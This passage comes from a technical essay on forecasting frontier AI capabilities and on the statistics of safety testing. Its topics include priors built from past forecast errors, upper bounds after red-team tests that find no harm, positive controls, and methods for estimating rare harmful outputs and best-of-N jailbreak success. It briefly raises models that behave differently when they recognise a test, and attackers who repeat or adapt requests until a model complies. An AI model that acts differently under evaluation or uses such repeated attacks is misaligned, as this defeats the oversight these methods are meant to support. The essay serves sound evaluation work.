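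Forecasters can also overcorrect after a surprise. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who joined METR soon afterwards, forecast a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. Opus 4.6 came out weeks later. By March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) thought the forecast was much too conservative and guessed more than 100 hours, while warning that estimates in this range were very noisy. METR's November figure was close to the original forecast. The January forecast has therefore been more accurate than the revision, although the new tasks make the comparison inexact and unreleased models may be stronger.

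An earlier prediction missed in the same direction. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) looked back in August 2025 at arguments for very fast progress that year, which might have meant an eight-hour horizon by then. GPT-5, which had just come out, had a horizon of a little over two hours. Greenblatt had taken eight hours seriously as a possibility but not as a central forecast, so this case tests the upper tail.

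### UK AISI's projections of cyber capability

The UK AI Security Institute applies METR's method to cybersecurity. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models up to October 2025, found that the length of cyber tasks that models complete unaided was doubling roughly every eight months. The institute called eight months an upper bound, so growth could be faster, and warned readers not to treat the report as a forecast.

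UK AISI soon revised its estimate of eight months. In a post quoted in Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, it put the doubling time at 4.7 months as of February 2026, for tasks that models complete 80% of the time within a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes). Task length grows 2.8-fold in a year if it doubles every eight months, and 5.9-fold if it doubles every 4.7 months. The forecast for the following year implied by the institute's data therefore became twice as high within three months.

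Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did significantly better than even the faster trend predicted. UK AISI wrote that it could not tell whether they were an isolated break or the start of a new trend. In either case, forecasters should start their next prior from a higher level, but they should raise the growth rate only if there is a new trend.

The test was too easy to settle the question. Both models solved nearly all of the longest tasks in the suite, even with the token limit, and UK AISI said that without the limit it could no longer calculate a reliable horizon. An evaluator who records this prediction error therefore knows its direction but only its minimum size.

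### Scaling relations

A scaling relation predicts a model's pretraining loss from the computing power and data used to train it. The loss measures how badly the model predicts the next piece of text. Developers fit the relation to small training runs and use it to predict the loss of a large run before they pay for it.

OpenAI recently published this kind of measure for 13 of its models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same held-out text from its own codebase. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that the measure fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. A forecaster extending the old slope from February to November would have predicted a fall of about 0.02, while the new slope gives about 0.12.

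This is an error in a trend over time, and it could have happened even if the scaling relation held perfectly. Loss falls faster when a developer uses more computing power or finds better training methods, and an outsider has to forecast both. The developer knows its own plans, so it can predict loss better than anyone else.

To set a prior for a dangerous capability, an evaluator must convert the predicted loss into a success rate at a task such as exploiting software flaws. This conversion requires data from past models and adds error even when the loss prediction is perfect. Small improvements in loss can also accompany large changes in what a model can do.

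### Results of the previous model

The simplest forecast, that a new model will score about as well as the last one, tends to be too low, since developers release new models because they are better. Opus 4.6 had more than twice the time horizon of Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released two and a half months earlier. Evaluators can correct for this by adding the usual growth for the time between releases, as in the worked example below.

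They also need scores for the two models from the same tests, because the choice of tests can change which models a new one appears to match. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. On the benchmarks that the developer chose to report, the model was about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, then two months old. On the benchmarks that CAISI had selected in advance, some of them non-public, it performed like GPT-5, then eight months old.

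The difference came mostly from particular tests. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of science questions, DeepSeek V4 scored 90% and Opus 4.6 scored 91%. On a non-public programming test, they scored 44% and 60%. CAISI combined all its results on a scale where 200 points represent a threefold difference in the odds of solving a task, and DeepSeek V4 scored 199 points lower than Opus 4.6. If Opus 4.6 solved half of a set of tasks, someone who assumed the models were equal would expect DeepSeek V4 to solve half too, but CAISI's results imply that it would solve only about a quarter.

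This error made the prior too high, and a correction learned from trend forecasts would have raised it further. Evaluators should therefore keep a separate record for each forecasting method.

### Surveys of experts and forecasters

Surveys collect forecasts of when AI will reach a given level, or what level it will reach by a given date, and usually report the median. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of such forecasts with what happened. Many of the forecasts came from LEAP, a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute that includes AI experts, superforecasters (people with the best records of predicting world events) and members of the public.

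Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress most. Experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it. On average, what these leaders expected within six months took between six and 18 months.

The largest errors were in mathematics and programming. In August 2025 Benjamin Todd, who was more optimistic than most of the panel, forecast that models would score 32% on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath by the end of 2026. They reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Todd also forecast 23% on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench Pro by the end of 2026, and models scored 53% by the end of 2025. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution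 to one in September 2026.

Other forecasts were much closer. Most of the panel expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%. Most expected METR's time horizon at 80% reliability to reach three hours by the end of 2026. It did so in April, and Todd's own forecast of six hours seems on track. Most forecasters also expected little effect on economic growth and employment by now, and Todd thinks they were right.

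Todd gives two reasons why the forecasts were too low. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so Todd set many estimates halfway between the fast trend and the slow one. Todd also misjudged how benchmark scores grow. When models improve steadily on a logarithmic scale, a score takes as long to rise from 2% to 4% as from 10% to 20%, so a low score can rise quickly. After correcting both mistakes in late 2025, Todd made more accurate forecasts.

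Todd's comparison is informal. He was scoring some of his own predictions and chose which others to compare them with. All the forecasts also cover the same few years, so the misses on FrontierMath, on LiveCodeBench Pro and in the researcher survey may all be due to faster progress on problems with checkable answers. If so, they are much weaker evidence of a lasting bias than the same number of independent misses would be.

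### Turning past errors into a prior

An evaluator with a list of past forecasts and outcomes can calculate the error of each forecast, then build a prior by correcting the new forecast for the average error and using the spread of the errors to set the prior's width.

For quantities that grow by doubling, forecast error should be measured in doublings, as the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the outcome to the forecast. The table below gives this error for METR's time horizons. Each forecast starts from an earlier model's horizon and doubles it every seven months. The figure for Opus 4.6 is the 12 hours that Cotra cites, and the others are METR's estimates on its January 2026 tasks.

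| New model | Starting model | Months between releases | Forecast (minutes) | Estimate (minutes) | Error (doublings) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.7 | 71 | 121 | +0.77 |
| Claude Opus 4 | o3 | 1.2 | 136 | 101 | −0.43 |
| GPT-5 | o3 | 3.7 | 175 | 214 | +0.29 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 | 3.6 | 306 | 320 | +0.07 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5 | 410 | 720 | +0.81 |

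The average error is +0.30 doublings, so the next forecast should be multiplied by 2^0.30, or about 1.23. The standard deviation of the errors is 0.52 doublings, but the prior should be slightly wider because the average comes from only five errors. Multiplying the standard deviation by √(1 + 1/k), where k is the number of past errors, gives 0.57 doublings, or a factor of about 1.5 either way.

For a model released two months after Opus 4.6, the uncorrected forecast is 14.6 hours and the corrected one is 18 hours. The chance that the model falls between 12 and 27 hours is roughly two in three. METR's estimate of at least 16 hours for the early version of Claude Mythos Preview is consistent with this.

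The result depends on which models are in the list. Without Claude Opus 4, which scored below o3, the average error rises to +0.48 doublings and the correction to a factor of 1.4. A list of only record-breaking models will exaggerate the bias, because it leaves out the models that fell short of the record. A developer should include every model it made a forecast for, including those it never released.

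The errors also include measurement noise, because METR's estimates for both the old and the new model are uncertain. This noise makes the prior too wide for a model's true horizon, though about right for predicting METR's next estimate. An evaluator who combines the prior with new test results will therefore give those results somewhat too much weight.

For success rates not close to 0% or 100%, it is simpler to measure errors in percentage points. Suppose that in the security example the evaluators' last five forecasts had errors of +12, −8, +15, −1 and +7 points, where a plus sign means the model did better than forecast. The average error is +5, so the prior mean rises from 30% to 35%. The standard deviation is 9.5 points, or 10.4 after the allowance for having only five errors. A Beta distribution with this mean and the adjusted standard deviation has a prior sample size of 20, the same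 as before.

The correction has a large effect near the threshold, although it looks small. It raises the chance, as estimated before testing, that the model can solve more than 50% of the tasks from 3.2% to 8.4%. After seven successes in ten attempts, that chance is 36% with the correction and 23% without it.

A common mistake is to correct for the same error twice. If evaluators have switched from assuming a seven-month doubling time to assuming four months, their old errors came from a method they no longer use, and adjusting new predictions for those errors would repeat the correction. They should apply the new method to past models, using only the data available before each release, and recalculate the errors.

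### Whether past errors will persist

Correcting for past errors assumes that the future will resemble the period when those errors were made. Most of the errors above come from 2025 and 2026, when progress was unusually fast. If progress slows, forecasters who have raised all their estimates will start to overestimate.

*METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, predicts a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027. It attributes the fast growth to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. Developers could increase spending on reinforcement learning quickly while it was a small part of their computing budget. Once it takes up a sizable share, that spending can grow only as fast as the budget itself.

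The slowdown had not happened by November 2026. The post put growth in time horizons at about tenfold a year, and Kinniment and colleagues reported a doubling time of 3.6 months, which is almost exactly the same rate. The errors could also get larger, because AI now speeds up AI research. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) cite a METR estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. This surprised them so much that they all moved their forecasts for a superhuman AI researcher to 2027. The most bullish of them had previously given a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029.

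An evaluator can give weight to both views. In the security example, suppose there is an even chance that the five-point bias has disappeared. The chance that the model is above the threshold is then the average of 3.2% (uncorrected) and 8.4% (corrected), or about 6%. This is still almost twice the uncorrected figure, so uncertainty about whether the errors will persist is a reason to make a smaller correction, but not to ignore the errors. The width of the prior should be based on the longest available record, including years when forecasts were too high.

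### Forecasts of benchmarks and forecasts of harm

Almost all of these errors concern test scores. Evaluators want to know about harm, which also depends on who has access to the model, what they try to do with it, and how well their targets defend themselves. UK AISI warned that its cyber results do not show how models would perform against defended company networks or when they will reach a particular capability threshold.

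Forecasters underestimated benchmark scores, but *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that people who extrapolate from those scores greatly overestimate what models do in ordinary work. At 80% reliability, time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks were 33 times as long as those OpenAI found for its own internal work, and 41 times as long as those Google found for its own. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's index of benchmark results, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

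A factor of 33 is about five doublings, far more than any error in the table of time horizons. But lowering every forecast of harm by that much would be a mistake. Much office work is hard to specify and depends on knowing the organisation, while an attacker can choose a task with a clear test of success, such as whether an exploit runs. Cyberattacks may therefore resemble the benchmark tasks more than most work does, and making a biological weapon may resemble them less, because it involves physical laboratory work.

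The main difficulty is that forecasts of severe harm have almost no outcomes to compare them with, so evaluators can't calculate how much to correct the forecasts or how wide to make the prior. The nearest substitute is a controlled study of uplift, such as the biology trial described in a later section, whose results experts predicted in advance. Until there are more such studies, evaluators can use the benchmark record to set a prior for test scores, but they need a separate, much wider prior for how those scores translate into harm.

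## What it proves when early testing finds no harm

Early tests for severe harm often find none, which evaluators call a null result. In the security example, the evaluators expected about three successes in ten, so even a short test should produce some. But when harmful outputs are rare, a short test will usually find nothing whether or not the model is safe. Evaluators then have to work out how much a null result should change the forecast.

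### The rule of three

Suppose a model gives a harmful output with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. The probability that n trials produce no harmful output is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest harm rate that is still reasonably compatible with a null result, set this probability to 5% and solve for p:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. It gives a 95% upper bound of 3/n on the true rate, because if the rate were higher, fewer than one in 20 rounds of n trials would find nothing. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3.

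| Trials without harm | Exact upper bound | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 520 | 0.57% | 0.58% |
| 2,100 | 0.14% | 0.14% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.03% |

AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. A model that refuses them all could still give harmful answers to one in 174 such prompts. A service that received a million similar requests a day could then give about 5,700 harmful answers daily.

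The rule of three uses only the test data. An evaluator who also has a forecast can use the beta-binomial update. If none of the n outputs tested is harmful, the estimate falls from the prior mean m to m × n0/(n0 + n), where n0 is the prior sample size. Suppose the forecast harm rate is 1%, with a standard deviation of 1%. Then n0 is 98, and 520 harmless outputs lower the estimate to 0.16%, about a sixth of the forecast. If the forecast and its standard deviation are both 0.1%, n0 is 998, and the same test lowers the estimate only to 0.066%, about two thirds of the forecast.

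### How far a null result moves the odds

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses likelihood ratios to study the same problem. Kaur compares two hypotheses about a model: that its harm rate is p, and that its rate is half of that. Halving the harm rate is the improvement that safety reports most often claim, according to Kaur. After n trials without harm, the likelihood ratio is

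[(1 − p)/(1 − p/2)]^n ≈ e^(−np/2)

Kaur measures the strength of evidence in bits, each of which doubles or halves the odds. The table gives the figures for 520 prompts, both for a test with no harmful outputs and for a test with exactly one. A likelihood ratio below 1 is evidence for the lower rate, and one above 1 is evidence for the higher rate.

| Higher rate | Lower rate | No harm: likelihood ratio | No harm: bits | One harm: likelihood ratio | One harm: bits |
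|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.07 | 3.8 | 0.15 | 2.8 |
| 0.5% | 0.25% | 0.27 | 1.9 | 0.54 | 0.9 |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.77 | 0.4 | 1.54 | 0.6 |
| 0.01% | 0.005% | 0.97 | 0.04 | 1.95 | 0.96 |

If an evaluator gives a 20% probability to a harmful-output rate of 1% and an 80% probability to a rate of 0.5%, finding no harm in 520 prompts lowers the 20% to 1.8%. If the two rates are instead 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result lowers it only to 16%. A model with a 1% rate should produce about five harmful outputs in 520 prompts, so finding none is surprising. A model with a 0.1% rate should produce about half of one, and it passes the test 59% of the time. A model with a 0.05% rate passes 77% of the time, so passing hardly distinguishes the two.

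This doesn't depend much on the choice of half as the lower rate. Even if the alternative were a model that never gives a harmful output, 520 prompts without one would provide only 0.75 bits of evidence against a rate of 0.1%.

Solving the formula for n shows that a null result cuts the odds tenfold after 458 prompts if the higher rate is 1%, 4,602 if it is 0.1% and 46,049 if it is 0.01%. How large a cut a developer should require depends on how bad each of the two possible mistakes would be, which a later section covers.

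Kaur's "evidential ceiling" is the largest factor by which one result can change the odds for a given testing budget. With 100,000 independent prompts, a null result can halve the odds only if the higher rate is above about one in 72,000. For rarer harms, Kaur recommends that developers stop asking for larger benchmarks, state that null results cannot settle the question, and name the other evidence they rely on. Kaur does not say which harms are that rare, because nobody has measured the rates for most catastrophic ones.

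The rate also depends on what the scorers count as harm. A stricter judge that flags borderline answers will record a higher rate, so a null result from that judge needs fewer prompts to be informative. But that judge measures a milder and more common kind of failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) collected 9,000 outputs per model and found gibberish in 6.1% of GPT-OSS's outputs and almost none of Gemma's, while Gemma failed to refuse in 14.1%. The predicted gap between the two models in real use therefore depended on the definition of failure.

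### When one harmful output outweighs a null result

If testers find exactly one harmful output in 520, the likelihood ratio is the product of two factors. The harmful output contributes a factor of 2, because it is twice as probable under the higher rate. The 519 harmless outputs contribute almost the same factor as a null result.

When harm is very rare, almost all the evidence from a test with one harmful output comes from the factor of 2, because the 519 harmless outputs have little effect. At a rate of 0.01%, such a test provides about 26 times as many bits of evidence as a test that finds no harm. The two results are equally strong evidence at a rate of about 0.13%.

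Above 0.13%, the null result is stronger evidence than one harmful output, and at about 0.27% one harmful output provides no evidence either way. Above that, a single harmful output is evidence that the model is safer. Testers should see about five harmful outputs if the higher rate is 1%, and two or three at the lower rate of 0.5%, so finding only one fits the lower rate better. Kaur's table lists the size of each effect but not its direction, so its figure of 2.8 bits for one harmful output at 1% is easy to misread as evidence of danger.

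The points above concern how often the model causes harm. If the question is whether the model can produce a certain harmful output at all, one reproducible example is much stronger evidence than any null result. Suppose a careful check would wrongly confirm such an example 2% of the time. A confirmed example then has a likelihood ratio of up to 50 in favour of the capability. If the capability appears only rarely, a null result has a ratio close to 1, because a model with the capability would usually pass the tests too.

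### What counts as one trial

Here too, n is the number of independent trials, which can be far smaller than the number of prompts. Red-teamers usually choose each probe based on the previous answers, and an expert who sends a hundred probes this way has run one trial by Kaur's count. All the probes come from the same person's ideas, so if those ideas are wrong, the probes will tend to fail together. A second trial requires a fresh start, with a different person or random seed and no shared notes.

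Suppose five experts each send 100 probes and none succeeds. An evaluator who counted 500 independent trials would put the upper bound on each probe's chance of success at 0.6%. Counting each expert as one trial gives an upper bound of 45% on the chance that another expert's campaign would succeed. The 45% figure is the right one for predicting what a determined attacker could do. Kaur thinks that if evaluators misuse the method in their own favour, they are most likely to do it by counting probes as trials.

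Fixed prompts can also be linked, because benchmarks often contain many variations on a few templates. The earlier formula for repeated attempts at one task also works for groups of similar prompts. If the 520 prompts come in groups of ten and results within a group have a correlation of 0.1, the effective sample size is 520/1.9, or about 274. The rule of three then gives an upper bound of 1.1%, up from 0.57%.

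Kaur warns that this formula is only a rough guide for null results. A more exact method gives each group its own harm rate, drawn from a Beta distribution. In this example, the upper bound is then about 0.82%, which is lower than the rough figure but still well above the bound for independent prompts.

Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 shows how easily a harm rate per prompt can be confused with a rate per response. Anthropic tested 328 prompts and reported four on which the model gave a response more harmful than a standard refusal, or 1.2% of prompts (95% interval 0.33% to 3.09%). But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and on one of the four prompts only about half of the responses showed the problem. Users receive single responses, but Kaur points out that the published figures are not enough to calculate the harm rate per response.

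### Positive controls

A null result is worth only as much as the test's power to tell dangerous models from safe ones. Let q1 be the probability that one run of the test finds harm if the model is dangerous, and q0 the probability that it finds harm if the model is safe. The likelihood ratio after n independent runs that find nothing is

[(1 − q1)/(1 − q0)]^n

The next table applies this to four kinds of red-teaming, starting from a 20% probability that the model is dangerous. The rate in the last row comes from the earlier example of a hard task with poor tools, and the other rates are Kaur's illustrations.

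| Independent campaigns, all without a finding | q1 | q0 | Likelihood ratio | Probability falls from 20% to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 10% | 0.11 | 2.7% |
| 5 | 90% | 85% | 0.13 | 3.2% |
| 5 | 90% | 90% | 1 | 20% |
| 1 | 20% | 5% | 0.84 | 17% |

A red-team campaign that succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones provides 3.2 bits of evidence for safety when it finds no harm. A fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 harmless responses to provide as much, if dangerous models responded harmfully to 0.1% of prompts and safe ones to 0.05%. A method that succeeds against 90% of both dangerous and safe models provides no evidence when it fails, however often testers repeat it.

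To estimate q1, testers need a positive control, which is a model known to have the capability. They run the same procedure on it and record how often they detect the capability. Kaur notes that developers often build such models but hardly ever report the detection rate, and without that rate nobody can tell how strong a null result is as evidence.

The control result also comes from a small sample. If testers detect the capability in ten out of ten runs, the true detection rate could still be as low as 74%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, even with no false alarms, one null result on the new model would cut the odds that it has the capability only by a factor of about four. The control should be only slightly above the capability threshold, because a much stronger model is easier to catch and its detection rate would overstate the chance of catching a borderline one.

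Estimating q0 requires runs on models known to be safe. If testers have none, they can assume the highest plausible value of q0, which gives a cautious estimate of the evidence's strength. The evidence is weaker if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test, because the detection rate on the control then overstates how well the test detects harm in that model.

### The probability of a harmful answer to each query

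A tester can estimate the probability of a harmful answer by sending the same query thousands of times, whereas sending it once shows only whether that one answer was harmful. Two queries might both get a harmless answer on the first attempt, even though one has a 1% chance of a harmful answer and the other a one-in-a-million chance. The 1% query is a much stronger sign of future problems, but a test that records only pass or fail would show the same result for both.

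Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how much harmful behavior testers miss when they check only one answer per request. They sent 313 plainly worded harmful requests to five small open models. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it gave only its most likely answer, but after 10,000 samples per request, it had given at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the model with the fewest harmful answers, the share rose from 0.3% to 18%. With few samples, Llama-3.1-8B seemed safer than Qwen2.5-7B, but beyond about 1,000 samples per request, it gave harmful answers to more of the requests than Qwen2.5-7B did.

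Ten thousand samples per query is too many for a test that lasts a few days, so researchers have developed methods that use these probabilities to predict rare harms from smaller samples.

### Forecasting the worst of many queries

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, predict the highest probability of harm among a large number of future queries. Their method has four steps:

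1. Estimate the probability p of a harmful answer for each of m test queries.
2. Convert each p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between each score and the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to a share of one in n and convert the score back into a probability. This is the forecast for the worst of n queries.

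The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums. For many distributions, the upper tail approaches a shape that makes this relationship linear.

In practice, the logarithm of the highest probability of a harmful answer shrinks in size by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose one test query in 100 has a probability of at least 0.1% (10^−3), and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least 1% (10^−2). Ignoring the minus sign, the exponent has shrunk by a third, from 3 to 2. If the pattern continues, it will be 1.33 for the worst of 10,000 queries and 0.89 for the worst of 100,000, which are probabilities of 4.6% and 13%. So even if no query in the test had more than a 1% chance of a harmful answer, we would expect a query with a 13% chance in wider use.

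Jones and colleagues generated up to 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 of the queries to forecast the highest score among 10,000 to 90,000 others, then checked the forecasts against the actual highest scores. The forecasts missed by an average of 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. Since 72% were within a factor of ten, a minority must have been very far off. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest score among 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, fitting a bell curve to all the scores, was too low 72% of the time and missed by an average of 2.4 powers of ten.

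Most of these results concern the probability of one fixed harmful sentence. Calculating that probability takes little compute, but it doesn't cover other ways of giving the same information. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for key words. In 75% of cases, the forecasts were right about whether the worst query would have more than a 50% chance of a harmful answer.

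The assumption most likely to fail first is that future queries will resemble the test queries. Jones and colleagues drew both from the same pool, so they tested the effect of more queries but not of different kinds of queries. Real attackers change their queries as they learn what works, and a forecast based on the old queries will then be too low.

Relying on ten scores is another weakness, because a different set of test queries could have a quite different top ten. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) shows mathematically that using so few scores biases the forecast even when the tail has exactly the assumed shape. For heavier-tailed distributions, such as the Pareto, the straight line itself is wrong.

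### From 100 attempts to 1,000

An attacker may also repeat the same request until the model complies. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) predicts how many requests will eventually succeed. Its method, SABER, uses the Beta distribution from the section on averaging, but here it describes how the success probability varies from one request to another.

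1. Try each request n times and count the successes.
2. Find the Beta distribution, with parameters a and b, that makes these counts most probable.
3. Calculate the share of requests that never succeeded in n attempts, and multiply it by (n/N)^a to predict the share that would still not have succeeded after N attempts.

The last step works because a request with success probability θ fails N times in a row with probability (1 − θ)^N. If θ follows a Beta(a, b) distribution across requests, the average of this probability falls roughly in proportion to N^(−a) when N is large. When a is small, many requests have success probabilities near zero, so extra attempts help the attacker less.

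Suppose 60% of requests succeed at least once in 100 attempts, and a is 0.4. If the attacker makes 1,000 attempts, the 40% that had not succeeded is multiplied by 0.1^0.4, or about 0.40. That leaves a predicted 16% that still have not succeeded and 84% that have. An estimate based on each request's observed success rate would be too low, as in the earlier case of persistent attackers.

Feng and colleagues tested this on 159 harmful requests, using all 12 combinations of three attack methods, two models and two automated judges. They ran every request 10,000 times to learn the true success rates, then gave SABER only 100 of those attempts. Its predictions for 1,000 attempts missed by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for the observed-rate calculation. The largest miss was 6 points, with a prediction of 82.5% and a true rate of 88.6%. The predictions were too low in nine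 of the 12 combinations and too high in two, so an evaluator should treat them as slight underestimates.

Testers who can make only a limited number of attempts also have to choose between testing more requests and trying each request more times. With a total of about 800 attempts, ten attempts at each of 80 requests gave an average error of 3.0 points. Five attempts at each of 159 requests and 20 attempts at each of 40 both gave about 3.5. With ten times as many attempts in total, the choice made almost no difference.

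This experiment is only weak evidence about rare harms. After 1,000 attempts, at least 72% of requests had succeeded in every combination, so the method was predicting the growth of a common failure over a tenfold range. The experiment did not test whether the method can predict the first success when testers have seen none. If no attempt succeeds, the counts contain no information about how the success probabilities vary.

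The assumption of a Beta distribution fails first. The distribution fitted the counts acceptably in nine of the 12 combinations, and the poor fits tended to have too many requests that almost always failed or almost always succeeded. A request that the model will never answer breaks the assumption, because under a Beta distribution every request succeeds eventually. Feng and colleagues suggest adding a separate group of requests with zero probability. But after 100 failed attempts, testers cannot distinguish a zero probability from one in 10,000, so they would have to guess the size of that group or make many more attempts.

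### Importance sampling

Angell and colleagues estimate the probability of harm for one query at a time by using a second model that gives harmful answers more often. The method, importance sampling, is a standard way of estimating rare events:

1. Make a less safe version of the model.
2. Sample answers to the query from this version, and have a judge mark the harmful ones.
3. Give each harmful answer a weight equal to its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the less safe version.
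4. Add up the weights and divide by the total number of answers, including the harmless ones.

Suppose half of 500 answers from the less safe version are harmful, and those harmful answers have an average weight of 1/5,000. The estimated probability that the original model gives a harmful answer is then 0.5 × 1/5,000, or 0.01%. This estimate draws on 250 harmful answers, while sampling the original model directly would produce only one in 10,000 answers on average.

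Angell and colleagues checked the method by comparing 1,000 weighted samples per query with 10,000 direct samples from the original model. The estimates generally agreed, and the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples for the same accuracy. The check is weakest for the rarest harms because the researchers left out queries that produced no harmful answers in the 10,000 direct samples. By the rule of three, such a query could still have a harmful-answer rate of 0.03%, so the check cannot confirm estimates of one in a million.

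They also used the method to show how little can be learned about other queries by testing one. They had another AI model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. Rewording one request raised Llama-3.1-8B's estimated chance of a harmful answer from about one in eight million to 28%. They accurately predicted the worst case among 70% of the reworded requests using the other 30%. But the split was random, so rewordings of the same request were presumably in both groups, which makes prediction easier than it would be for new topics.

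Importance sampling fails first when the less safe version rarely gives some kinds of harmful answer that the original would give. Those answers should have very large weights, but a small sample will probably contain none of them, so the estimate will usually be too low. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which outside testers often lack. Any mistakes by the judge also become errors in the estimate.

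Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, found larger errors when they tested importance sampling against a method of their own. With 1,024 samples from Llama-3.1-8B, importance sampling's average estimates were off by 31%, 44% and 129% in three categories of harm with true rates of 2.6%, 3.8% and 0.25%. Their own method was off by 14%, 16% and 26%. It samples only from the original model, but at several points during generation it copies the partial answers that seem to be heading toward harm, drops some of the others, and adjusts the weight given to each remaining answer to compensate.

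The comparison may be unfair to importance sampling. In the category with a true rate of 2.6%, only 2.3% of the answers in the importance sample were harmful, so the supposedly less safe version was no more harmful than the original. With a true rate of 2.6%, counting harmful answers among 1,024 direct samples would typically give a relative error of about 19%. Importance sampling is useful only when the second model produces the harm far more often than the first, and testers should check this before they rely on the weights.

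Liu and colleagues estimated how often a small story-writing model produced toxic text, then widened the definition of toxic and reused the same samples. The error of importance sampling rose from 3% to 58%, because it drew its samples from a second model that targeted the old definition and seldom produced the newly included text. For most versions of their own method, the error stayed within about 2%. An evaluator who expects the definition of harm to change should keep samples from the original model.

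Pernice and Aranguri (2026), in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, blend the original model with a less safe version in varying proportions. They measure the rate of harmful answers in blends where it is high enough to count, then extend the trend to the original model. They tested the method on a small model, Qwen 3 4B, using requests that had produced no harmful answer in 100 attempts. It predicted which of these would produce at least one within 100,000 attempts as well as direct sampling did with up to 30 times as many samples. This shows that the method can rank requests by risk, but not that its estimated probabilities are accurate. The method also assumes that the logarithm of the rate falls in a straight line as the blend approaches the original model, a pattern the researchers observed but did not derive from theory.

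These methods can return an estimate of exactly zero when they fail to find any harmful example, and an evaluator should not read that as proof of safety. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, studied this problem on very small models, with events as rare as one in a billion. Their own method usually did best when they penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, but a method that tended to overestimate could do better when they penalised underestimates much more. Someone screening for catastrophic harm may therefore reasonably prefer a method with a known upward bias.

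### Whether test prompts resemble real use

Every bound and forecast in this section applies only to queries like those tested. A null result on one set of prompts puts no limit on the harm rate for a different set, unless the evaluator can justify a link between them. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) argues that the queries a model receives after release differ from those in its evaluation partly because language use changes over time. It found that recent test results predicted later performance better than results pooled over all dates.

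Kaur compared two benchmarks of harmful requests with 9,089 queries from real users. Benchmark prompts scored 0.18 for textual similarity with one another and 0.057 with the real queries. This shows that the benchmarks do not represent ordinary use, though their designers never meant them to. The benchmarks may still resemble real attackers' requests, but Kaur could not check because no large public collection of such requests exists.

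A developer can test the link by comparing its predictions with what happens after release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) did this for GPT-5.4, using a sample of real traffic to predict how often the model would misbehave in use. In six of nine categories of disallowed content, these predictions were closer to the actual rates than estimates from deliberately difficult prompts were. However, assuming that the previous model's rates would continue worked about as well. The simulation was more accurate than that assumption in 11 of 20 categories, but not on average. The previous model's rate is therefore a strong prior for misbehaviour common enough to appear in a developer's records, and a new test has to be quite informative to improve on it. If a harm has never appeared in those records, the previous model's rate is itself a null result, and the rule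 of three applies to it too.

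## Picking the safest of several checkpoints

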